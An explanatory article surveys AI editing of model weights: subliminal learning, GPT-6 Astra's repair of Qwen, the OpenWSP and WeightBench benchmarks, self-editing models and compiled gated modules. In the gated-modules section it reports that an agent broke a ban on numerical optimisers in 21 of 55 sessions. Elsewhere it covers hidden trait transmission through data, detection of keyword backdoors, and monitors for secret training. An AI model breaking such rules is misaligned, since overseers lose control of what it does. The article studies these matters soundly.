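In emergent misalignment, a careful reader of the training data could have noticed the vulnerable code. Cloud and colleagues' 2025 experiments on subliminal learning used data with no such clue. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers give one model, the teacher, a prompt saying that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's output. The data never mentions cats, but the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

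Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B. It occurs when the teacher and student share a base model, and a short calculation shows why that matters.

Let the base model have weights θ, and suppose that the teacher's weights are θ + δ, where δ is small and carries the trait. (For a teacher that has only a prompt, let δ be a weight change with roughly the same effect.) On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J lists how much each output responds to each weight. The student starts from θ and trains to copy the teacher's output on x. If it minimises half the squared difference, its first gradient step is

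ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with δ is

η · δᵀJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's weights, and it points partly towards them whenever the two outputs differ. This is true whatever x is about. Copying the teacher on numbers moves the student towards the whole of δ, including the part that concerns cats. A student with a different base has a different J, and the gap between its outputs and the teacher's mostly reflects other differences between the two models. The calculation then gives no reason for its steps to line up with δ.

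The argument covers one small step in which all the weights can change, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size. It can't predict how strongly a trait will pass on after thousands of steps, or whether the training method matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that LoRA causes the effect. Outsiders can't check this for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

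Even if the effect turns out to be limited to LoRA, reading the training data is not enough to check a LoRA adapter, at least when the data came from a model with the same base.

### A small change to the weights can be a large change in behaviour

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning show that narrow training data does not guarantee a narrow change in behaviour. A weight change can be called small because few weights changed, because they moved a short distance or because the difference between the old and new weights has low rank, but none of these measures the change in behaviour.

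The analysis behind CrispEdit shows why the distance the weights move is a poor guide to how much an edit harms the model. Near a well-trained model, a weight change Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In large networks, the curvature is steep in a few directions and almost flat in most. In a model with two weights and curvatures of 100 and 0.01, moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.00005. The second would have to move a hundred times as far to raise the loss by the same amount.

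Gupta and colleagues' disabling edits are the most direct evidence that a local edit can damage the whole model. Each was a rank-one change to a single matrix in a single layer, the smallest possible edit by rank and location, yet it left the model unable to do anything useful. On average, these edits left the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did, so a limit on distance might have blocked them. It would not have prevented the gradual forgetting that came first, which built up over hundreds of edits of normal size.

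## Can an AI agent repair a model by editing its weights directly?

ROME and its successors apply the same formula to every fact. An AI agent could instead study one model, work out what is wrong with it and choose which weights to change. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Their post, published on 2 November, named the practice weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and writes another network's weights without gradient training.

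According to the post's summary, Astra does this "natively". Honnibal (2026) objected the next day, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, that the experiments use quite different techniques. In some, Astra saw a network's weights as plain numbers and had no tools. In others, it wrote Python programs to analyse them and could sometimes run the network too. The table sorts the experiments by what Astra had to work with.

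| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play three small video games | 20,000 | A description of each game | Beat the longest-trained network on one game |
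| Name the language a small text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 right |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 forward passes | Beat trained networks |
| Tell which of two models flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed until Astra could also see attention patterns |
| Repair Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | Python and 50 forward passes | Maths score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
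| Improve Gemma 3 270M at maths | 270 million | Python and 50 forward passes | Failed |

Every experiment on a language model used Python. Each "forward pass" in these budgets covers a whole batch of problems, so 50 passes allow far more than 50 test answers.

### What Astra could do from raw numbers

The repair of the car's controller is the only one Astra made without tools. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and the controller had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, accepts the measurement but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

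Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiments on small networks in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra's three new networks for Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. To rule out the possibility that Astra had memorised the weights, they also asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. Those networks averaged 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

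Astra seems to design a strategy and then translate it into weights. In its original Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero. When Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to turn one of these networks back into Python, both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So a network written this way has readable source code, which a trained network lacks. But the plain programs that the models wrote for the same games scored higher than their networks. Where no short program exists, the method does much worse. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of every digit and 96.7% for ordinary training.

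Reading a trained network was a narrower task than it sounds, because each game network takes a 10 × 10 grid with inputs labelled by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Large weights in the first layer therefore show where on the board each kind of object appears. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) mapped these positions with three lines of Python, and a person can recognise most of the games from the map. Much smaller models can do some of this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got the right answer for three games from an open model, although Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in under 40% of 132 attempts.

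They also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. Astra found where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. It recognised Whac-A-Mole in all three runs but wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to hit it.

The gap between noticing a fault and understanding it was wider with language models. Goworek and colleagues trained small models to write gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Using the raw weights, Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training. It did so in 7 of 10 when the poison came from fine-tuning, but that result could easily be luck. Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did, so it didn't have enough information to write a repair.

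### How Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In this mode it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a problem its developers warn about in the documentation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Takehi and colleagues published Astra's full logs. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used them to reconstruct the repair:

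1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned productively, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran the texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. This is the list of 1,024 numbers, for each token, to which every layer adds its output.
3. It subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a "loop direction", u.
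4. It edited the output matrices of the feed-forward layers in layers 15 and 19, so that they pushed the residual stream away from u.

Each column w of such a matrix is a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, in an amount that depends on the input. The dot product u·w measures how far the column pushes towards looping. Astra replaced each chosen column with

w − α(u·w)u.

Setting α = 1 removes the push along u. Astra settled on α = 6, which multiplies the push by −5, so a column that used to push by 0.1 towards looping now pushes by 0.5 away from it. The repair reversed and strengthened the push, although people often describe it as removing a direction.

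Finding u took 15 minutes. To choose the columns and the value of α, Astra tried a series of edits on practice problems, which took about eight hours and 28 forward passes.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Correct on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| α = 1 in all columns | 33% |
| α = 2 in all columns | 43% |
| α = 3 in all columns | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
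| The 64 columns per layer that push most towards looping, α = 6 | 55% |

The final edit covers 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, or 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. On the final tests it had these effects:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

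Outsiders can check this edit unusually well because the edited checkpoint is public. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared it with the original. Only two matrices differed, each in 64 columns and by a rank-one change. Syed recovered the formula, including the multiplier of 6, from those differences. Rounding had left 884 of the 131,072 weights at their old values. Syed also reran the test and got 55.7% with roughly the original scoring, or 52.1% when counting only answers the model had finished.

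The edit has been tested more thoroughly than the process that produced it. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of forward passes, and that more passes did not always help. With 25 passes, Astra's edit brought the model's MATH-500 score to only 14.1%, and the model scored lower on IFEval than it did with the 10-pass edit. Nobody knows how much a second run with 50 passes would differ from the first.

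### Was the repair routine?

Much of the criticism concerns the starting score of 7.9%. Users can switch off Qwen's thinking mode, and in Syed's tests the unedited model then scored 41.0% on MATH-500, so changing this setting gives most of the reported gain. The edited model scores higher than 41.0% when it is allowed enough tokens for thinking, but it then uses an average of about 22,000 tokens per answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 6.7%.

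Takehi and colleagues had conceded part of this in their post, writing that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". The failed attempt on Gemma 3 270M supports that reading. That model rarely loops, so there was little looping to remove, and its maths score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Syed also tested the edited Qwen with thinking off, to see whether the edit had damaged the mode that already worked. Its MATH-500 score fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, a difference that chance would produce about 7% of the time. Its scores rose from 55.5% to 57.3% on school maths and from 34.1% to 36.6% on programming. These results don't show clear damage, but benchmark averages are a weak test of whether the edit left other behaviour unchanged.

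People also disagree about whether the repair needed a frontier model. Takehi and colleagues described the general ability as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Goedecke replied that a competent researcher would have done the same thing by writing looping and non-looping texts, finding the difference in activations, and weakening the weights responsible. (The loops start much earlier than the 32,000 tokens Goedecke gives, which is where the test cut the answers off.) Honnibal makes a similar argument but grants that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all of these tasks.

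Barry and Syed also tested conventional algorithms. Barry noticed that once u is fixed, choosing how much to change each column is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. If h lists the activations that feed the matrix at a token and v lists the change to each column along u, the edit adds (v·h)u to the residual stream. Barry used a solver to find the smallest v that makes v·h clearly negative on looping tokens and keeps it near zero on productive ones. Two solves of about a minute each replaced Astra's eight-hour search.

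| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program with an automatic direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

A simple program that detects repetition labelled the tokens for the automatic direction, so that step used no language model. Both versions still used the layers Astra had chosen.

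Syed used ordinary gradient descent and did not need Astra's layers. The method trains only the weights with the largest gradients, using Qwen's own correct answers, produced with thinking off. Changing 1,398 weights raised the score at 4,096 tokens from 15.4% to 42.9%, and changing only 140 raised it to 39.0%. Agents can also write very small edits. Syed cites *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), in which an agent's edit of 1,023 weights raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45 points.

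Comparisons with random edits are mixed evidence of how much skill the repair took. Astra's own control, a random direction in the same two layers, barely helped, so the direction clearly mattered. Syed trained weights at random positions. Training 1,398 of them gave a score of 16.3%, hardly above the unedited model's, but training 139,750, slightly more than Astra changed, gave 43.4%, almost as good as the 45.5% from carefully chosen positions. An edit to only 0.016% of a model's weights can therefore be large enough that training works at nearly any location.

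Even so, Astra's edit scored higher at 32,768 tokens than Syed's 1,398-weight edit (52.1% against 45.7%). Syed's edits mostly make the model stop sooner. With the 1,398-weight edit, the model finished 87.6% of its answers under the original test conditions, but only 52.2% of those were right. With Astra's edit, it finished 67.8%, and 76.8% of those were right. Astra's edit also acts 40% to 56% more strongly on looping text than on text that finishes normally, while the core of Syed's edit amounts to adding the same vector everywhere.

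The two kinds of edit could also be merged. Adding Syed's 139,750-weight edit at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%, ten points above Astra's alone, but adding it at full strength gave 49.7%. Syed chose the strength by trying three values on the test, so 62.2% is slightly inflated, though quarter strength also beat Astra's edit alone, with 59.8%.

### OpenWSP: how general the ability is

One successful repair is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed on different faults, and it doesn't show how the agent succeeded. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than from understanding the weights.

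OpenWSP, a benchmark released on 30 November, tests how well AI agents can interpret and edit a model's weights directly (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026, *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*). Its 152 tasks use language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. Agents work in Python with gradients disabled, and the benchmark shuffles the order of units and attention heads so that agents can't recognise a public checkpoint. In "read" tasks, the agent works out how someone made or altered a model. In "edit" tasks, it makes a specified change to the model's behaviour, and in "skill" tasks, it makes the model better at something, such as writing database queries. A score of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 100 means a perfect result.

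The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 51.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 33.7, and the best open-weight model scored 7.5. Astra was not tested.

In one task, an agent must edit a model's weights so that it predicts a particular word after another, such as "violin" after "ladder". The score multiplies three measures: how often the new word appears where it should, how rarely it appears where it shouldn't, and whether predictions on ordinary text stay as good as before. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.4. When the trigger was a two-word phrase, its score fell to 56.8, and only one other agent scored above 10. A phrase is harder because the edited model has to respond to the two words together but not to either one alone. Results on other tasks varied just as widely. Three agents removed a planted backdoor perfectly or almost perfectly. But when agents had to improve a base model's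 maths without seeing its instruction-tuned version, none closed more than 26% of the gap between the two.

Agents edited weights much better when they could run the model. Moreira and Lumburovska gave agents 14 editing tasks twice, once with access to forward passes and once without. Access raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average score from 55.0 to 77.9 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 25.4 to 74.7.

They also tested the agent on four of the skills under stricter rules. Under "hand design", the agent had to reason its way to an edit and could use at most 10 forward passes to inspect and check it. Under "search", it could try many edits and keep the best, using up to 50 passes.

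| Agent | Usual rules | Hand design | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.4 | 37.2 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 14.6 | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.0 | 6.6 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26.8 | 0.4 | 38.5 |

Each score comes from one run of each of four tasks, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but all four agents lost about half their score or more when they had to design the edit by hand. They mostly succeed by trial and error, as Astra did when it spent eight hours adjusting α. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 37.2 suggests that the best agents can also design some working edits with little testing.

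The skill tasks measure only the target skill. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy on database queries from 34% to 97% by changing a single tensor, about 940 of a model's 360 million weights. In another, it raised accuracy at drawing simple shapes from 12% to 100% by changing all 290 tensors. OpenWSP scores both edits as near-perfect, although the second could have ruined the model for everything except drawing.

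### WeightBench: the cost of side effects

WeightBench, which Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, introduced the same month, does charge for side effects. An agent's score on a task is

gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c),

where D is the drop on tests of other abilities, u is the share of the permitted edit size that the agent used and c is the share of the permitted computation. A drop of 10% on other abilities cuts the score by a fifth, while using up the whole budget for edits or computation cuts it by only a tenth. Software also watches for attempts to train the model or run it secretly, and any run that triggers an alarm scores zero until a person has reviewed it. Marasini and colleagues had not yet reviewed any, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

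Marasini and colleagues' benchmark has 42 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 out of 1 on the six that involve writing a network from scratch, but 0.404 on the 13 repair tasks. Four of the repair tasks involve reasoning loops like Qwen's, and only Opus (on three) and Sonnet (on one) scored above zero on any of these. Marasini and colleagues conclude that no agent came close to a repair fitted with gradients, and that most attempts failed to fix the target behaviour without harming other abilities. On both benchmarks, agents write small networks or make simple associations far more reliably than they repair language models.

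Five tasks test whether an agent can recognise an impossible request. The Gemma experiment showed that an edit can unblock an ability the model already has but can't easily add knowledge it never had. Agents had to tell these two situations apart, and the Claude models did no better than guessing, so a developer can't rely on an agent to say when a model needs more training instead of an edit.

### A model that edits itself

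Astra is much larger than the model it repaired. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could repair itself by editing its own weights. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its weights, its graded answers to practice problems, a Python session without gradients, and 20 forward passes. In the main experiment, their software tested the finished edit once on held-out problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

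The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. Looping was again part of the fault. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

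Smaller models in the same family could not repair a model by editing its weights. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion model's edits brought the score to zero in its own tests, and it withdrew them. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 0%, despite having run 18 tests. Withdrawing bad edits is therefore as important as writing good ones, and an outside test that could block the edit would have prevented the damage.

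Fan and colleagues also asked the 27-billion-parameter model to repair a copy of itself in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as the normal weights. The intact model found the matrix and wrote new values without seeing the originals. The repair raised the copy's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 0% to 33% and recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. Rows that large should be easy to spot with simple statistics, so this fault is much easier to locate than a learned habit. Restoring the old checkpoint would have fixed the copy completely.

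### Editing a recommender in production

Companies may get more from such edits when they have a clear score to improve and plenty of test data. In *Weight Coding*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to edit the 147-million-weight model that selects images for Pinterest's image search. Their main measure was recall@10, the share of the images users engaged with that the model had placed in its top ten. On days of data held out from the search for edits, the best edit raised recall@10 by 15.0 percentage points, a relative gain of 24%. An ordinary update to the model typically gains around 1%.

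Some of the improvements came from simple edits. Resetting 128 values that control how one module scales and shifts its activations gained 10.1 points by itself. Deleting the outputs of four trained branches of that module gained 6.1 points, so on this measure the branches had been making the model worse. Since such simple edits helped this much, the production model evidently had a lot of room for improvement.

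The agent relied heavily on search. It evaluated over 2,000 edits and about 190,000 search candidates, using an evolution strategy, which randomly changes chosen weights and moves them towards the versions that score best. This is optimisation without gradients, and the agent mainly decided where to apply it. The whole process took about a quarter of the computing time of a normal fine-tuning run.

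With so many attempts, some edits will look good by accident. When Hou and colleagues retested edits that had changed recall by more than a point, 23% had the opposite effect on another day. One trial edit made the model's representations of different images collapse together, which produced ties. Recall rose from 0.626 to 0.639 because the test counted ties in the model's favour, so the researchers changed the rule to count them against it.

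The tests for side effects included separate scores for new, old and product images, and the share of results that went to already popular items. These checks matter because adjusting a single number in one edit could move the share of new images in the top ten anywhere from 2% to 70%. Engineers decided which edits to try on real users. In those trials, people saved 8.4% to 10.7% more images from the edited model's results, although some of those saves may have replaced saves from Pinterest's other sources.

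## Can new abilities be written into a model as separate components?

Astra's repair of Qwen let the model finish answers it could already work out. Adding an ability that a model lacks requires new computation. If someone can write that computation as a program, they could in principle translate the program into weights.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each token. Operations on single tokens correspond to feed-forward layers. To move information between tokens, a program selects the positions that meet some condition and averages a variable over them, which is roughly what an attention head does. For example, this program works out what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

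1. Set is_x to 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

On the input "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Weiss and colleagues used RASP programs to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, then trained transformers of that size. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) skips the training and compiles each operation in a program directly into a block of weights, then arranges the blocks in layers. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, so variables can't interfere by overlapping. This uses more space than necessary. The program above takes 14 dimensions, but a version compressed by gradient descent worked as well with six. A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but it stored one variable in a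 different form, so the source code no longer described the model exactly.

*ALTA*, a later language and compiler, adds loops and can express addition of numbers of any length. For all these compilers, a person has to be able to write the solution, a limit that Weiss and colleagues stated at the start. Lindner and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever compile a full language model.

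One proposal is to compile a component and insert it into a trained model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adds two hand-written components to a trained model and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, November 2026) adds components on a larger scale and has an AI agent write them.

### Gated components

The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and the models it changed were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. It added new attention heads and feed-forward neurons to the existing layers. In 54 of 55 official sessions it left every original weight alone. For a token with activations x, a changed layer computes

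y = f(x) + g(x) · c(x),

where f is the original layer, c is the new component and g is its gate, a single number calculated from x.

The gates use ReLU or step functions, which can return exactly zero. Suppose s measures how well a prompt matches the format of a multiplication question, with 1 for a perfect match. The gate ReLU(10s − 9) is 1 when s is 1, and exactly 0 whenever s is 0.9 or less. Adding zero leaves f(x), and everything computed from it, the same to the last bit. A smooth gate would return a small number such as 0.0001, which later layers could amplify. An ordinary LoRA adapter has no gate and adds a nonzero term to the layer's output for almost every input.

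One addition module in Qwen has 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers. It works as follows:

1. A head checks that the word "Reply" is in its expected place in the prompt.
2. Other heads measure how long the numbers are and fetch the two digits for the column being answered.
3. Two further layers work out whether the columns to the right produce a carry.
4. The last layer adds the digits and the carry, and raises the score of the correct next digit.

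### The patch record and the sealed test

The agent could change a model only through patches, which are Python scripts that build the new tensors. The software recorded each patch's hash and the patch it followed, and could revert it. A patch is similar to a Git commit, and unlike a stored weight difference, it keeps the code that produced the new tensors.

Each session allowed 50 passes. The agent could use one pass to run up to 512 prompts or to read activations for up to 1,024 texts, and it could study the weights without using a pass. For multiplication, the agent had practice problems of up to six digits, and the software blocked longer ones. It could also use a pass to learn its accuracy at each length on a separate validation set, but it never saw those problems.

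Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test problems, pass marks and wording for reporting most outcomes before the first session, and later timestamped their hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. A frozen evaluation program ran the final test once. Other machines rebuilt all 45 finished modules from their saved patches, and each rebuilt file had the same hash as the original.

Some scores from the sealed final test were accidentally revealed three times, and Rivadeneira Quintero wrote the rule for choosing which modules to combine after the first of these. Among four tracking modules that tied on validation, the rule selected the one whose partial final-test score had been revealed. Because the modules had tied, this probably had little effect on the result.

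For three of the five tasks, the agent's manual described designs that had worked in earlier trial sessions, so those results show that a fresh agent can turn a documented design into working weights. For the other two, the manual described only what to compute, so the agent had to work out the design itself. The rules banned gradients and numerical optimisers, but an audit found that in 21 of the 55 sessions the agent had set some constants by a small numerical search. None of these searches fitted weights to the answers to practice problems.

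### Results

Besides multiplication, the modules covered six subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. In three of them, the model must track who holds which object after a series of swaps, with 3, 5 or 7 objects. In the other three, it must decide whether someone in a chain of liars and truth-tellers tells the truth, whether a walk ends where it began, and whether a logical expression is true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen. The LoRA adapters were trained on as many examples as the agent could run within its budget.

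| Task | Original model, reasoning step by step | Module | LoRA | Module, reworded | LoRA, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 objects | 38.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 48.4 |
| Tracking 5 objects | 16.8 | 99.4 | 86.4 | 93.7 | 35.0 |
| Tracking 7 objects | 18.4 | 99.2 | 80.9 | 92.7 | 28.5 |
| Liars and truth-tellers | 83.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 55.8 |
| Walks | 80.8 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
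| Logical expressions | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Multiplication, lengths the original can't do | 0.3 | 100.0 | 1.3 | not tested | not tested |

The multiplication modules solved every test problem up to 20 digits, more than three times the length of the longest problems the agent could run. They did equally well in Gemma, where LoRA reached 2.1% accuracy. A correct algorithm works at any length, but the agent also had to read the digits correctly from positions it had never seen in use. In one session, validation accuracy was between 52% and 94% at 14 to 20 digits, and the agent fixed the module.

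Rivadeneira Quintero then put five modules into one copy of Qwen, covering multiplication and all six subtasks. The model's BIG-Bench Hard score, on a scale where 0 is chance, rose from 19.95 to 41.05, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores at most 35.01. This doesn't make the small model a better reasoner, because the whole gain came from those six subtasks, where perfect scores would have added 21.37 points. Its scores on the other 18 subtasks did not change.

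The lack of change is the more unusual result. The combined model's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text was exactly 0, compared with an average of 0.13 per token for the LoRA adapters. It also gave the same answers as the original to all 15,845 questions in five other tests.

The comparison is with the original model in 32-bit precision, which the modules need. The most likely next token differed from the released 16-bit version's at about 237 of every 10,000 positions. The change in number format caused all of these differences, but a user who switched files would still see them.

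### Where the modules failed

Of the 50 sessions on multiplication and the reasoning tasks, five reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module. Four of the 45 finished modules had measurable side effects. The worst by one measure changed the most likely token at 44 of every 10,000 positions, and another lowered a score for following instructions by 2.2 points. A gate is exactly zero only on inputs that don't trigger it, and a prompt that resembles the task can trigger it by mistake. A KL of 0 on Wikipedia is therefore strong evidence that a module doesn't change the model's predictions on ordinary prose, but it doesn't prove that the same holds for every input.

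Rewording was a bigger problem than the table shows. An early tracking module scored 31%, 30% and 25% on reworded problems with 3, 5 and 7 objects. The three-object score is close to chance. The manual for later agents then included a warning that sentence structure would vary, so the final test covers a kind of rewording they had been told to expect. Even with the warning, one tracking module fell to 76.8% with seven objects. The combined Gemma model solved every reworded walk in which the walker always faces forward, but only 57.7% of those with turns.

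The addition modules look back over a limited number of columns, so they can fail when a carry has to pass through a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9. In 4444444445 + 5555555555, for example, the last column produces a carry and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry travels all the way to the front. The modules' test could not be expected to find this fault, although a programmer who read the algorithm would test for it first. A column of random digits adds up to 9 one time in ten, so all the columns in a given run of eight do so once in 100 million.

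Modules can also conflict with each other. During development, a module whose gate opened at every line break disrupted the tracking module. A new module was therefore added to the combined model only if adding it changed no answer on any module's practice problems. This check, which ordinary merging lacks, kept the multiplication module out of Gemma's combined model.

### What this adds to a calculator

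For arithmetic alone, an external calculator is more useful. It handles any numbers, and a model can call it in the middle of a longer problem. The addition modules respond only to one fixed question, so they can't help with a sum inside a word problem. Even perfect addition and subtraction would help Qwen only modestly, because most of its mistakes evidently have other causes. When Rivadeneira Quintero gave it a flawless calculator for both operations, its score on GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, rose from 23.5% to 28.25%.

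The same objection applies to the puzzles. Rivadeneira Quintero cites a system by Donaldson that scores 100% on the tracking and liar tasks using a parser and an exact solver outside the weights. The study's plan included comparisons with an external solver, but the final test did not include them.

The modules answer in a single forward pass, without a tool call. They are mainly valuable as evidence that an agent can add a missing computation to a trained model, with no measured change elsewhere and a record from which others can rebuild the module. In practice, they would be worth the effort only for a computation that has to happen inside the model, where its other abilities could use the result. Nobody has yet shown a module used that way.

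### WeightCode: keeping the program instead of the edit

Each of those modules fits one base model. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, instead keep a program p that calculates an edit for whichever network it receives:

W′ = p(W, I).

W is the network's weights, and I is what the user knows about the new task, such as a rule or some examples. Claude Opus 5.5 writes the program once, and the program then runs without a language model.

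One test used a small transformer that turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only on its own, and it got every longer command with "jump" wrong. Given the grammar, the program replaced the 128 numbers that represent "jump" with the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", then wrote 129 output weights for the jump action. Accuracy on the longer commands rose from 0% to 99.8%, and the old commands were unaffected. The first change alone did not raise accuracy, and the second alone raised it to 26.9%. In another test, a simulated robot learned to pick things up from eight demonstrations and succeeded in 98.4% of attempts.

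Li and colleagues also wrote ten programs that help small image classifiers cope with noise or low contrast, and ran each on five networks trained from different random starts. On average, the programs kept between 83% and 110% of their original gain. Copying the finished edits to those networks gave no gain, and reordering the units to match before copying recovered little or none of the benefit. However, all the networks had the same architecture, and each run needed labelled images. A fine-tuning recipe repeated on the new networks kept a similar share of its original gain, but that gain was smaller than the programs'.

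The gates in these programs are only approximately inactive on images they are not meant for. One opens on 99.5% of the patches in noisy images and 0.5% of those in clean ones. A later edit can also overwrite a gate whose units appear unused, a risk that exact gates might share. A program for low contrast selected units that were idle on clean images and overwrote the two that held the noise gate, which broke the answers on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test images. Programs that were written to account for the noise edit, and checked against it, left the noise gain almost unchanged.

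### Models that aren't transformers

If an agent writes every weight, the model doesn't need a design suited to gradient descent. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) asked three language models to write a network that answers school science questions with four options. When allowed to choose the design, all three built a table of facts. For example, to answer a question about what helps a bird fly, the network searches for a row that matches both the question and one of the options, such as a row saying that hollow bones make birds light.

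Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both the tables and the small transformers. The best table answered 54.4% of questions correctly, compared with 36.1% for the transformers. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the subject scored 82.1%. An ordinary keyword search over the same kind of written facts scored about 48%, so most of the table's accuracy comes from the facts' text.

The tables are easy to edit. Removing one line changed about one of 3,530 answers on average. Each row uses only about seven of 3,368 concepts, so rows seldom overlap. By comparison, removing a line changed about five answers in one written transformer and 1,351 in another, whose script drew all its codes from a single random sequence. However, the model with tables can only recall what someone wrote down.

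### Abilities nobody can write down

The components written so far depend on a known algorithm, but most of the abilities that make language models useful don't have one. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent was always told what to compute, and the paper lists giving it only practice data as future work. Ok and Lee had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks that recognise objects from raw pixels, and the networks were right 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In this task, no single pixel has a meaning that Claude could use to write the network.

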